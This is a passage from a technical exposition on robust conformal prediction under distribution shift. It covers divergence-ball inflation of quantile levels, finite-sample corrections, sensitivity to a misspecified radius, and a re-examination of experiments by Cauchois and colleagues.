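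But their theorem also covers calibration data that do not come from a single distribution. In one example, the probability of a binary outcome alternates between slightly below and slightly above one half. The distance between a long sequence of this kind and any exchangeable sequence is nearly 1, the maximum, so the simple bound is useless. The swap bound still limits the loss to four times the size of the alternation.

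The theorem also allows fixed weights that favour recent data. Suppose each step back in time adds at most 0.0001 to the total variation from the test distribution. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration points, the bound on the coverage gap is 10 percentage points, as large as the α of a 90% target. If the weights shrink by 1% per step, the bound is 2 percentage points, so a weighted quantile at level 92% guarantees 90% coverage. The threshold is less stable, however, because the weights add up to only about 100 instead of 1,000.

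### Small movements of every score

Total variation treats a small movement of a score in the same way as a large one. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball of Aolaritei and colleagues separates them. Each score can first move by at most a distance ε, and up to a fraction ρ of the probability can then move anywhere. For ρ < α, their worst-case quantile is

Quantile(1 − α + ρ; P0) + ε,

and the worst-case coverage at q is P0(S ≤ q − ε) − ρ, or zero if this is negative. Setting ε = 0 gives the total-variation results. Their proof compares joint distributions of old and new scores, so it does not need a 1-coercive generator.

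They describe f-divergences as limited to shifts that put no mass where P0 has none. This is true of chi-squared and KL, but total variation is also an f-divergence, and its ball contains shifts that do put mass there because its slope is finite.

Their description of the ball also shows when 1 − α + ρ is slightly too cautious. A total-variation shift can replace up to a fraction ρ of the scores, and which ones it replaces may depend on their values. In the worst case, it replaces only scores that the threshold would have covered. If replacement is independent of the score, as it might be for a camera that fails at random, coverage is at least (1 − ρ)β. The critical radius is still α, but the required level falls to (1 − α)/(1 − ρ), which is 94.7% instead of 95% for α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.05.

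The allowance ε matters most when all scores shift a little. Suppose scores are exponential with mean 1 and every score increases by 0.10. A threshold of 2.40, the original 2.30 plus the increase, restores 90% coverage. The total variation between the two distributions is 0.095, so the total-variation rule requires level 99.5% and a threshold of 5.33. If every score increases by 0.11 instead, the total variation is 0.104, and the rule gives no finite threshold.

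## What correction does a finite calibration sample need?

The inflated level β = g⁻¹(1 − α) refers to a quantile of P0, but the user has only n calibration scores drawn from P0. The obvious substitute is the plug-in threshold, the empirical quantile at level β, which is the ⌈nβ⌉-th smallest score.

For a chi-squared ball of radius 0.01 and a 90% target, β is 0.93489, so the plug-in threshold is the 935th smallest of 1,000 scores. Its guaranteed coverage is slightly below 90%. Raising the threshold by at most one rank restores the target on average over calibration sets. For the target to hold for most individual calibration sets, the threshold has to be about a dozen ranks higher.

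### Coverage of the plug-in threshold

Theorem 1 of Cauchois and colleagues gives a lower bound for the coverage of the plug-in threshold q̂. If the divergence of P from P0 is at most ρ, then

P(S ≤ q̂) ≥ g(⌈nβ⌉/(n + 1)),

where the probability averages over both the calibration scores and the new score S.

The proof conditions on the calibration scores, so the threshold q̂ is a fixed number with coverage B = P0(S ≤ q̂) under P0. Because the new score is independent of the calibration scores, the threshold's coverage under P is at least g(B), by the definition of the worst-case coverage function g. This conditional bound is their Proposition 2.

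Averaged over calibration sets, coverage is at least the average of g(B). Since g is convex, this is at least g(average of B) by Jensen's inequality.

The average of B is the probability that a fresh draw from P0 is at most the ⌈nβ⌉-th smallest calibration score. The fresh draw and the n calibration scores are exchangeable, so this probability is at least ⌈nβ⌉/(n + 1) by the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction. Because g never decreases, substituting this lower bound for the average of B completes the proof.

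The published theorem uses g for the true divergence, which can differ from ρ. When the true divergence is smaller than ρ, its g is at least as large as the g for ρ, so the bound above still holds. Cauchois and colleagues print this inequality backwards in the 2020 appendix, but their conclusion relies on the correct direction.

### How large the shortfall can be

The fraction ⌈nβ⌉/(n + 1) can be smaller than β, but never by more than β/(n + 1). A convex function lies above its tangent lines, so the tangent to g at β limits the resulting loss of coverage. Since g(β) = 1 − α,

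P(S ≤ q̂) ≥ 1 − α − c/(n + 1), where c = β g′(β).

This is Corollary 2.1 of Cauchois and colleagues. For the chi-squared generator ½(t − 1)²,

g′(β) = 1 + √(2ρ)(2β − 1) / (2√(β(1 − β))).

With α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.01, the slope is 1.249 and c is about 1.17, so the shortfall is at most 0.12 percentage points for 1,000 scores and 1.16 points for 100. The constant c grows with the radius, reaching 2.24 for chi-squared and 2.67 for KL at ρ = 0.10.

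Part of this shortfall comes from the proof. The bound treats P as the worst distribution for every possible threshold, but the worst distribution changes with the threshold and P can't change with the calibration sample. For continuous scores, the exact worst case is easy to compute. Let ℓ(u) be the probability, over calibration sets, that the threshold lies below a new score at percentile u of P0. Average miscoverage under P is the expected value of ℓ under P. Because ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1, the earlier chi-squared formula gives the worst case as mean + √(2ρ × variance), using the mean and variance of ℓ under P0.

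The table shows the results of the theorem and this exact calculation for a chi-squared ball of radius 0.01 with a 90% target. The last two columns are for the corrected threshold derived next.

| Scores n | Plug-in rank | Coverage from the theorem | Exact worst-case coverage | Corrected rank | Coverage from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 86.3% | 87.2% | 20 | 92.2% |
| 100 | 94 | 89.5% | 89.9% | 95 | 90.7% |
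| 1,000 | 935 | 89.9% | 90.0% | 936 | 90.0% |

With 1,000 calibration scores, the exact worst-case coverage of the plug-in threshold is already slightly above 90%, so the shortfall in the theorem does not occur. With 20 scores, worst-case coverage falls short by almost three percentage points. The correction has so little downside that there is no good reason to leave it out.

### The corrected rank

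Corollary 2.2 removes the shortfall by running the same procedure with a slightly smaller miscoverage,

α_n = 1 − g((1 + 1/n)β).

This looks complicated, but most of it cancels. The procedure takes the inverse g⁻¹(1 − α_n), which is (1 + 1/n)β. The empirical quantile at that level has rank ⌈n(1 + 1/n)β⌉, so the corrected threshold is the

⌈(n + 1)β⌉-th smallest calibration score.

With this rank, the proof of Theorem 1 gives coverage of at least g(⌈(n + 1)β⌉/(n + 1)), which is at least g(β) = 1 − α.

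For n = 1,000, α_n is 0.0988 and the rank is ⌈1001 × 0.93489⌉ = ⌈935.8⌉ = 936. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 901st score, which is 35 ranks lower. Of those 35 ranks, 34 account for the shift and one for the finite sample.

A user does not need to compute α_n in practice. The corrected rank is the one that ordinary conformal prediction uses for a coverage target of β, so the user can pass the miscoverage α′ = 1 − β to any standard split conformal program. The program already applies the n + 1 correction, so also using α_n would correct twice.

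*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses the same approach for a different threat, an adversary who may perturb inputs by a limited amount. It raises the nominal coverage until a worst-case lower bound on coverage reaches the target, then takes the corresponding quantile of the calibration scores.

### Inflate first, then correct

The order of the two steps matters. Suppose a user first applies the finite-sample correction to the target, obtaining (1 + 1/n)(1 − α), and then inflates the result with g⁻¹. The resulting level is never higher than the correct one and is usually lower. Because g is convex and g(0) = 0,

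g((1 + 1/n)β) ≥ (1 + 1/n) g(β) = (1 + 1/n)(1 − α).

The level (1 + 1/n)β is therefore at least as high as the one that comes from correcting first.

In the example with 1,000 scores, the correct order gives a level of 93.583% and the wrong order gives 93.561%. After rounding up, both select the 936th score. But with 150 scores, the correct order selects the 142nd score and the wrong order selects the 141st. The theorem guarantees only 89.86% coverage for the 141st score. With this ball, the wrong order selects a rank one too low for about one sample size in five.

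Larger radii make the mistake more common. For a KL ball of radius 0.10, the two orders disagree for about two sample sizes in three. With 1,000 scores, the correct rank is 985 and the wrong order gives 984. The loss of guaranteed coverage is small in all these cases, but the user can avoid it with no extra work.

### The smallest usable sample

A finite threshold requires the corrected rank to be at most n. The condition (n + 1)β ≤ n is equivalent to

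n ≥ β/(1 − β),

a requirement that Zhao and colleagues also derive. With fewer scores, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. The table gives the minimum sample sizes.

| Target | ρ | Ordinary | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9 | 36 | 60 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 9 | 118 | 3,821 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 19 | 36 | 40 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 19 | 115 | 372 |

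The minimum calibration sample size is 1/α′ − 1, rounded up, which is why the size required for a KL ball rises so steeply with the radius.

As in the total-variation example, the plug-in threshold doesn't show whether this requirement is met, because ⌈nβ⌉ never exceeds n. For the twenty parcel errors, with a 90% target and a chi-squared radius of 0.10, the plug-in threshold is the largest error, for which the theorem guarantees only 85.7% coverage. The corrected rank is ⌈21 × 0.97278⌉ = 21, which exceeds the 20 available errors, so the threshold should be infinite.

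At the minimum sample size, the threshold is the largest calibration score, which varies a lot from sample to sample. A stable threshold therefore needs many more scores than the minimum.

### Exchangeable or independent scores

The abstract of Cauchois and colleagues' paper claims nearly valid coverage "under only the condition that the training data be exchangeable", but Theorem 1 makes a stronger assumption, that the calibration scores are drawn independently from P0 and the new score is independent of them. Zhao and colleagues also assume independence when they apply the result, as does *When Environments Shift*.

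Exchangeable calibration scores are not enough to guarantee coverage. If all n scores are copies of a single draw from a continuous P0, they are exchangeable, but the threshold is that draw whichever rank is used. An independent new score from P0 falls below it half the time. A milder version arises if all the calibration parcels are weighed on the same badly adjusted scale on the same morning.

Exchangeability is enough if the new score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, because the joint-distribution argument used earlier for total variation extends to any f-divergence. Suppose the n + 1 scores would be exchangeable without the shift, and the shift changes their joint distribution by a divergence of at most ρ. Coverage at the k-th smallest calibration score is then at least k/(n + 1) before the shift and at least g(k/(n + 1)) after it. With k = ⌈(n + 1)β⌉, coverage after the shift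 is at least 1 − α.

This argument also proves Theorem 1 without Jensen's inequality. When the scores are independent and only the new score's distribution changes, the divergence between the two joint distributions equals the divergence of P from P0. The abstract's claim is therefore correct for a suitable definition of the ball, although the paper's theorem is narrower.

### Coverage for one calibration set

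A depot that computes one threshold and uses it for thousands of parcels needs a coverage guarantee for its own calibration set, not just an average over calibration sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that no distribution-free method can guarantee the target coverage for every finite calibration set, so the depot has to accept a small probability that its coverage falls below the target.

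If P0 is continuous, the P0-coverage of the k-th smallest score follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) study how shifts change this distribution in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*. They describe a shift in the test data as a map from coverage under P0 to coverage under P. Proposition 2 of Cauchois and colleagues shows that this map lies on or above g for every P in the ball.

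Ramos and colleagues give an example with 30 scores and a 90% target, where the ordinary threshold is the 28th score. Without a shift, about 15% of calibration sets produce coverage below 85%. Under the worst shift in a chi-squared ball of radius 0.01, about 37% do. The correction raises the threshold to the 29th score, which lowers this proportion to 16%, close to the figure without a shift.

For 95% confidence, k should be the smallest integer for which a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) variable B is at least β with probability at least 95%. The worst-case coverage g(B) is then at least 1 − α for at least 95% of calibration sets.

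A binomial count gives the same k without a Beta function. The k-th score has P0-coverage below β exactly when at most n − k of the scores lie at or above the β-quantile of P0. The number of scores at or above that quantile is binomial with n trials and probability α′ = 1 − β. For n = 1,000 and α′ = 0.0651, this number is at most 52 with probability 4.95% and at most 53 with probability 6.5%. The largest n − k within the 5% limit is therefore 52, so k = 948.

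This guarantee holds for all distributions in the ball at once. Whether a calibration set is bad depends only on P0, so the same 5% of sets are bad for every P. The choice of k is also exact, because if B is below β, some distribution in the ball gives coverage below the target.

Concentration inequalities offer another way to choose k. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives short proofs of two bounds for ordinary split conformal prediction. In both, the coverage of an empirical quantile is at most γ below its level with probability at least 1 − δ. One bound, which Duchi attributes to Vovk, uses Hoeffding's inequality and has γ = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). The other uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the smaller variance at high levels. The last two rows of the table apply these bounds with β as the required P0-coverage.

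| Rule, for n = 1,000 | Rank k | Calibration sets with worst-case coverage of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 901 | under 0.01% |
| Plug-in | 935 | 47% |
| Corrected | 936 | 52% |
| Beta, 95% confidence | 948 | 95% |
| Bernstein, 95% confidence | 956 | 99.7% |
| Hoeffding, 95% confidence | 974 | over 99.99% |

The corrected rank meets the coverage target on average, but for only about half of individual calibration sets. The same is true of ordinary conformal prediction without a shift. The concentration bounds are valid but unnecessarily cautious here. Their main advantage is that they also apply where no exact distribution is available. Ties are no reason to prefer them, since Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the Beta distribution is still a lower bound on coverage when ties occur.

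For exponential scores with mean 1, moving from rank 936 to rank 948 raises the typical threshold by about 7%, from 2.73 to 2.94. The extra allowance shrinks as 1/√n, while the average correction shrinks as 1/n. With 100,000 scores, 95% confidence requires a level of about 93.6%, compared with the inflated level of 93.5%.

Requiring 95% confidence also raises the minimum sample size. The largest calibration score has P0-coverage below β with probability βⁿ, so a finite threshold requires βⁿ ≤ 0.05. For a 90% target and a radius of 0.10, the minimum is 109 scores for chi-squared and 180 for KL, about three times the earlier minimum. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) similarly uses the inverse Beta distribution to find the calibration size for a chosen confidence when there is no distribution shift.

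A large shift magnifies sampling error, because a small change in P0-coverage changes worst-case coverage by g′(β) times as much. With 1,000 scores and the corrected rank, the standard deviation of worst-case coverage is about 1.0 percentage point at a radius of 0.01, close to that of ordinary conformal prediction without a shift, and about 1.8 points at a chi-squared radius of 0.50. The larger radius requires a higher level β, where P0-coverage varies less, but g′(β) is 6.4.

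### Sharper results when the density ratio is known

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives sharper guarantees for individual calibration sets when the user knows more about the shift. It assumes that only the distribution of inputs changes, and that the user knows the density ratio of test inputs to calibration inputs and a constant B that bounds it. The method weights each calibration score by its ratio and takes a weighted quantile at a level slightly above 1 − α.

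Earlier bounds for this method treated the sample as if it were B times smaller. Pournaderi shows that the relevant factor is the average ratio over the fraction α of the test population where the ratio is largest, which is usually lower than B. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the test population, with everything else unchanged. The largest ratio, B, is about 21, but the average for α = 0.05 is 5.2.

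These results do not improve on the Beta rule for a divergence ball. None of them takes a worst case over an f-divergence ball, and without a shift the simpler bounds reduce to those of Vovk and Duchi. They do show how much a user can gain from knowing the ratio. In the subgroup example, the weighted quantile starts from a level of 95% and adds only an allowance for sampling. Without the ratio, a user who knows just the size of the shift needs the following levels before any finite-sample correction:

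| What the user knows | Value | Level for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.010 | 96.0% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.100 | 99.1% |
| Largest density ratio | 21 | 99.8% |

The last row corresponds to a method by Park and co-authors, which Pournaderi uses as a baseline. The method takes the unweighted calibration scores, lowers the allowed miscoverage to α/B and applies an exact binomial confidence bound. This is the same as the Beta rule above for a ball that limits the density ratio. Pournaderi calls the method conservative because its miscoverage on the test population is typically far below α.

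Pournaderi also proves a lower bound on the coverage error of any rule with a single threshold. Even when the user knows the ratio, coverage deviates from the target by order √((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n) for some score distribution, where χ² is the unhalved divergence. A rule that reaches the target coverage on most calibration sets must therefore exceed it for some distributions, by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√n.

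## What coverage remains when the real shift is not the assumed one?

The guarantee for a ball of radius ρ requires the test distribution to lie in that ball. A user cannot check this without labelled test data, so coverage outside the ball matters too.

### A radius that is too small

Let ρ be the radius that the user assumes and ρ* the true divergence of P from P0, and write g_ρ for the worst-case coverage function at radius ρ. The threshold sits at level β = g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α), so coverage under P is at least

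g_ρ*(β) = g_ρ*( g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α) ).

For a chi-squared ball with α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.01, β is 0.9349. If the true divergence is 0.04, the floor is

0.9349 − √(2 × 0.04 × 0.9349 × 0.0651) ≈ 0.865.

The table gives the floor for other values of ρ*. The last column shows the chi-squared floor for a user who keeps the ordinary 90% quantile.

| True divergence ρ* | Chi-squared, threshold for ρ = 0.01 | KL, threshold for ρ = 0.01 | Chi-squared, no inflation |
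|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.005 | 91.0% | 91.1% | 87.0% |
| 0.01 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| 0.02 | 88.6% | 88.3% | 84.0% |
| 0.04 | 86.5% | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| 0.10 | 82.5% | 80.4% | 76.6% |
| 0.50 | 68.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |

Cauchois and colleagues call this "graceful degradation", and their Theorem 1 gives the same floor for the plug-in threshold with ⌈nβ⌉/(n + 1) in place of β. For chi-squared, the floor simplifies to

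1 − α − (√ρ* − √ρ) · √(2β(1 − β)).

If the real shift is four times as large as assumed, coverage therefore falls below the target by exactly as much as inflation raised the level above it, which is 3.49 points in this example. In the row for 0.04, coverage is still 5 points higher than it would be without inflation.

When the shift is larger than assumed, miscoverage can grow proportionally more for stricter coverage targets. If the true divergence is 0.04 instead of the assumed 0.01, miscoverage can rise from 10% to 13.5% for a 90% target and from 1% to 1.73% for a 99% target.

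Overestimating the shift makes the prediction sets larger than they need to be, but coverage stays above the target. A user who assumes a divergence of 0.04 when the true value is 0.01 takes the 95.7% quantile and gets at least 92.9% coverage. For exponential scores, the threshold is 15% larger than necessary.

Ai and Ren prove a similar floor for their method, which reweights the calibration scores to match the test inputs. In their result, ρ* is the largest divergence between the old and new label distributions at any input, and the user must obtain the radius from separate data. Errors in the weights lower the floor further, by up to the total variation between the reweighted inputs and the real test inputs, multiplied by the slope of g_ρ* at β. In the chi-squared example with ρ* = 0.04, the slope is 1.5, so each percentage point of total variation lowers the floor by up to 1.5 percentage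 points.

### The wrong divergence

Coverage can also fall short when the user has the right radius but the wrong divergence. Suppose the threshold comes from a chi-squared ball, but the real shift is only known to lie in a KL ball of the same radius. For a 90% target, coverage can fall to 89.7% at a radius of 0.01, a negligible loss. It can fall to 85.0% at a radius of 0.2 and to 78.9% at 0.5, because the KL ball allows rare errors to become much more common.

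Now suppose that one parcel in a thousand has a damaged label, which causes larger errors than any P0 can produce, and that the other parcels are unchanged. The total variation between P and P0 is 0.001, but the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite. Neither divergence gives a useful bound, because Theorem 1 of Cauchois and colleagues requires a finite ρ*, and the floor drops to zero as ρ* grows. But an infinite divergence is not evidence that coverage has collapsed, since a threshold at the 93.49% level still covers at least 0.999 × 93.49%, or 93.4%, of the new parcels.

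One remedy is to treat the two parts of such a shift separately. If a fraction ε of the test scores can be anything and the rest follow some distribution in the ball, coverage is at least (1 − ε)g(β). The user inflates for a target of (1 − α)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01 and a chi-squared radius of 0.01, protecting against new kinds of error raises the level for 90% coverage only from 93.49% to 94.21%.

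### The cost of converting one ball into another

It is tempting to convert a KL radius into a total-variation radius, because the total-variation rule needs only an addition. Pinsker's inequality makes this possible:

total variation ≤ √(KL divergence / 2).

A KL radius of 0.01 limits total variation to at most √0.005 ≈ 0.0707. Adding this to the 90% target gives a level of 0.971, while the direct KL calculation gives only 0.937.

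| KL radius | Total-variation bound | Level after conversion, α = 0.10 | Direct KL level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.050 | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 100% | 94.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.158 | no finite threshold | 96.9% |

The converted level is safe but more conservative than necessary. At a radius of 0.01, it raises the threshold for exponential scores from 2.77 to 3.53, which is enough to protect against a KL radius of 0.055. The conversion is useless from a radius of 0.02 upwards, because the total-variation bound has reached α.

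The loss arises because Pinsker's inequality has to hold for every event, including those with probability one half. For small shifts, a KL divergence of ρ can change the probability of an event with probability β by about √(2ρβ(1 − β)). The product β(1 − β) is 0.25 when β is one half but only 0.059 at the 93.7% level, so the inequality overstates the possible change there by a factor of about two. For chi-squared, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound on total variation, √(ρ/2), which is just as loose.

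If a user has independent reasons to believe both a KL bound and a total-variation bound, the level computed from each bound is valid on its own, so the lower of the two is enough.

### Shifts that cannot occur

The main objection to the construction is that the ball contains many shifts that could not happen in the application. If a change leaves the scores unchanged, as a new packaging colour might, a threshold at the 93.49% level covers 93.49% of new parcels, and the inflation provides no benefit.

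Coverage usually exceeds the target when only the inputs change, too. Let m(x) be the probability that the prediction set misses the true label at input x, and let a be its average under the calibration distribution. If labels depend on inputs as before, the new miscoverage is the average of m over the new inputs. The chi-squared formula for losses between 0 and 1 applies to m, so over all input distributions within radius ρ the worst case is

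a + √(2ρ × variance of m(X)),

as long as the density ratios stay non-negative. A ball on the joint distribution has a(1 − a) in place of the variance, and the variance can never be larger than that.

In the depot example, the ordinary threshold misses 2% of boxes and 18% of bags. The variance of m is 0.0064, while a(1 − a) is 0.09. At a radius of 0.18, the worst input shift gives 14.8% miscoverage, the same as the move to four bags per box. The worst shift in the joint ball gives 28%. Inflating for the joint ball means using the 98.13% quantile. Even if all the remaining misses are bags, the move to four bags per box makes them only 1.6 times as common, so coverage is still at least 97.0%. That is at least seven points more than the 90% the user asked for, and it requires larger prediction sets.

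The strength of the objection depends on how noisy the labels are. If the input determines whether the prediction set misses the label, m(x) is always 0 or 1 and its variance equals a(1 − a). A change in the inputs alone can then make the missed cases more common and reduce coverage as much as any joint shift. Image classification is close to this case, because the image usually leaves little doubt about the label. For parcels that look identical but vary a lot in weight, the joint ball is much too conservative.

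The bound is exact when the user knows only the radius, so the user must know more about the shift to get smaller sets. For example, a depot manager who knows that no kind of parcel will become more than 1.6 times as common can use the density-ratio rule, which requires a level of only 93.75%.

Ai and Ren get such knowledge from unlabelled test inputs, so their ball has to cover only the change in how labels depend on inputs. In their simulation, they draw 50 independent normal inputs, move the means of two of them by η in opposite directions, and change how labels depend on inputs by a KL divergence of 0.01. The KL divergences of the two changes add up, so a joint ball needs a radius of η² + 0.01, while theirs needs only 0.01. The levels below follow from the KL equation with a 90% target.

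| η | Joint KL radius | Level for the joint ball | Scores needed for a finite threshold | Level after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 94.9% | 19 | 93.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 99.7% | 338 | 93.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 99.994% | about 17,000 | 93.7% |

The simulation has 1,000 calibration scores, so the joint ball cannot give a finite interval in the last row. Reweighting requires good estimates of the weights, and at η = 0.8 the weights are so uneven that the effective sample size is about 280. Reweighting is still clearly the better choice for an input shift this large.

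### Uneven coverage and poor scores

The inflated guarantee is still marginal, so coverage can remain uneven across groups. At the 93.49% level, if bags are half of the parcels and all the misses fall on them, their coverage is only 87%.

A larger radius can protect a group, because restricting the population to one group is itself a distribution shift. For a group with share π of the calibration population, the chi-squared divergence of that shift is ½(1/π − 1). Guaranteeing 90% coverage this way for every group that makes up a tenth of the population would require a radius of 4.5 and a level of 99.89%. However, a level of 99% is enough, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most a tenth of it.

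*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that methods that make no assumptions about the distribution cannot achieve exact coverage at every input. They can guarantee coverage over a restricted class of groups, but guaranteeing it over arbitrary subsets of the inputs can make the prediction sets very large.

Choosing a better score often improves coverage under shift more than raising the level does. Cauchois and colleagues give the example of a regression whose noise grows in one direction of the input space, where ordinary split conformal prediction covers too little at the noisy end. Suppose that half of the parcels are boxes and half are bags, and that the model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 kg for boxes and 2 kg for bags. One score is the absolute error, and the other is the absolute error divided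 by the standard deviation for that type of parcel.

| Score | Level | Half-width, boxes | Half-width, bags | Coverage, boxes | Coverage, bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 90% | 2.6 kg | 2.6 kg | 99.1% | 80.9% |
| Absolute error | 93.49% | 3.0 kg | 3.0 kg | 99.8% | 87.2% |
| Scaled error | 90% | 1.6 kg | 3.3 kg | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Scaled error | 93.49% | 1.8 kg | 3.7 kg | 93.5% | 93.5% |

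With the absolute error, inflation widens the intervals for boxes, which did not need widening, and still leaves coverage for bags below 90%. The scaled error gives similar coverage for boxes and bags, with shorter intervals on average. It also keeps overall coverage steady when the mix changes. If four parcels in five become bags, coverage at the 93.49% level is 89.7% with the absolute error and remains 93.5% with the scaled one.

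Inflation also cannot repair a model whose scores rank labels badly. A higher threshold only adds the labels with the next-lowest scores, however badly the model has ordered them. In a synthetic regression, Cauchois and colleagues replace the correct coefficients in the score step by step with unrelated ones. By the last step, the variance of the calibration residuals has tripled, so intervals at any given level are 73% longer. For a 95% target, the half-width grows from 1.96 to 3.39 at the ordinary level, and from 2.21 to 3.83 at the inflated level for a chi-squared radius of 0.01.

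In classification, the extreme case is a score that carries no information about the label. With ten possible labels, prediction sets built from such a score contain 9 labels on average at the 90% level and 9.35 at the 93.49% level.

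## What have experiments and applications shown?

The coverage guarantee is proved for every distribution in the ball, so experiments add little to it. They can show whether real shifts are small enough to fall within a ball of usable radius and how much larger the prediction sets become. Cauchois and colleagues published the first tests together with the method, using nine regression datasets, a synthetic regression and three image collections. Only the tests on the nine datasets use a fixed radius.

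### Nine regression datasets with a fixed radius

The nine datasets come from the UCI repository, a public collection of standard benchmarks. Cauchois and colleagues split each dataset into equal parts for training, calibration and testing, fit a random forest, and use absolute error as the score. They target 95% coverage and repeat the procedure over 50 random splits.

The experiments create a shift by reweighting the test examples. Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(a·u), where u is the position of its input, measured from the mean, along the direction in which the test inputs vary most. The tilt a ranges from −0.64 to 0.64. Reweighting changes how common each kind of input is, but not how labels depend on inputs. Even small tilts often pushed the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction below 95%, sometimes far below.

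The robust version uses a chi-squared radius of 0.01 throughout. This is roughly the median divergence across all datasets and tilts, so about half of the shifts lie inside the ball. Moving the mean of a normally distributed input by 0.14 standard deviations produces a divergence of 0.01. With the generator ½(t − 1)², this radius raises the threshold from the 95% to the 97.3% quantile.

This brought average coverage back above 95% on five datasets where the ordinary method had fallen short. For each dataset, the table lists the divergence that Cauchois and colleagues report, the equivalent movement of a normal input, and the lowest coverage possible at that divergence with the 97.3% threshold.

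| Dataset | Chi-squared divergence | Equivalent movement, in standard deviations | Worst-case coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta ailerons | 0.02 | 0.20 | 94.0% |
| Abalone | 0.03 | 0.24 | 93.3% |
| Kinematics | 0.04 | 0.28 | 92.7% |
| Puma | 0.05 | 0.31 | 92.2% |
| Airfoil | 3.65 | 1.45 | 53.5% |

All five divergences exceed the radius, so the theorem does not guarantee 95% coverage for any of them. Cauchois and colleagues report one divergence per dataset, although the divergence depends on the tilt, and the weaker tilts may well lie inside the ball.

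On the airfoil data, the reported divergence is 365 times the radius. The worst distribution at that distance would raise the miss rate from 2.7% to 46.5%, a factor of 17. Since average coverage stayed above 95%, the tilts raised the average miss rate by a factor of less than 1.9. As in the depot example, a change in the inputs also makes well-predicted examples more common, so the input divergence is a poor predictor of the loss of coverage.

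The airfoil result does not mean that a radius of 0.01 protects against divergences of 3.65, because a shift with a divergence of only 0.05 could lower coverage to 92.2% if it targeted the examples with large errors. The airfoil measurement is also less precise than the others, because the weights at a divergence of 3.65 are so uneven that the test examples carry about as much information as one-eighth as many equally weighted examples.

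The other four datasets (ailerons, banking, and the Boston and California housing data) had larger shifts. Coverage still held on ailerons. Any shortfall on the other three does not contradict the theorem, because shifts that large are outside the ball.

Cauchois and colleagues found similar results with KL divergence, which is unsurprising because the KL level at this radius and target is 97.5%, almost the same as the chi-squared level.

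The study supports only the conclusion that a modest rise in the quantile level can maintain coverage under moderate changes in the inputs. It does not show that a user could have chosen the radius beforehand, because Cauchois and colleagues set it using the shifts they were about to test. Their plots for these datasets show coverage but not interval length, so it is also unclear how much wider the intervals became.

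### A synthetic regression with a known shift

In the synthetic regression mentioned earlier, the label is a linear combination of ten standard normal inputs, with coefficient vector θ0, plus standard normal noise. The score is the squared error of a prediction that uses the coefficients

θ_t = √(1 − t²)·θ0 + t·θ1,

where θ1 is a unit vector at right angles to θ0. The model is correct at t = 0 and entirely wrong at t = 1. There are 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test points, and Cauchois and colleagues average the results over 20 runs. In the test data, the mean of the first input moves from 0 to 2.

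This shift in the inputs is very large, with a chi-squared divergence of 26.8. A user who set the radius to that value would need a quantile level of 99.995% for 95% coverage, and more than 21,000 calibration scores to get a finite threshold.

At t = 0, however, the score is the squared noise, so its distribution does not change. The shift affects coverage only through the model's mistakes. The following figures can be calculated exactly if θ0 points along the first input and θ1 along the second.

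| t | Ordinary coverage after the shift | Level needed for 95% coverage | Chi-squared radius that gives this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 93.7% | 96.1% | 0.0017 |
| 0.8 | 90.8% | 97.6% | 0.015 |
| 1 | 78.9% | 99.5% | 0.20 |

The input divergence is 26.8 in every row, but the required radius never exceeds 0.20. For the same change in the inputs, a better model needs less inflation.

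Cauchois and colleagues report the pattern this calculation suggests. The ordinary method's coverage deteriorates seriously as t grows, while the robust sets keep proper coverage over a reasonably wide range of t. At t = 0, where no inflation is needed, the robust sets are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones.

They also argue that the robust method gives higher coverage for sets of the same size. This comparison is misleading because, with a fixed score, both methods center their intervals on the same prediction, so intervals of equal length are identical. Any difference in coverage at equal size must come from comparing different values of t, where the models differ in quality.

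The radius in this study comes from the data. The procedure samples 5,000 random directions in input space. For each direction, it considers slabs that contain at least a third of the calibration points and finds the one with the lowest coverage. It then raises the threshold until this lowest coverage reaches 95% for 95% of the directions.

The sets are slightly larger at t = 0 because the lowest measured coverage among many slabs falls below 95% by chance, even when true coverage is the same everywhere. A third of the calibration set contains about 1,667 points, so measured coverage on a fixed slab of that size has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

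The experiment is a limited test of the inflation formula because the procedure finds a threshold first and then looks up the radius that matches it. It would produce the same prediction sets with chi-squared, KL or no divergence at all. The formula only identifies which other shifts the threshold covers. The study therefore tests the estimate and the formula together, and the measured coverage depends mainly on the estimate.

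### New test sets for image classifiers

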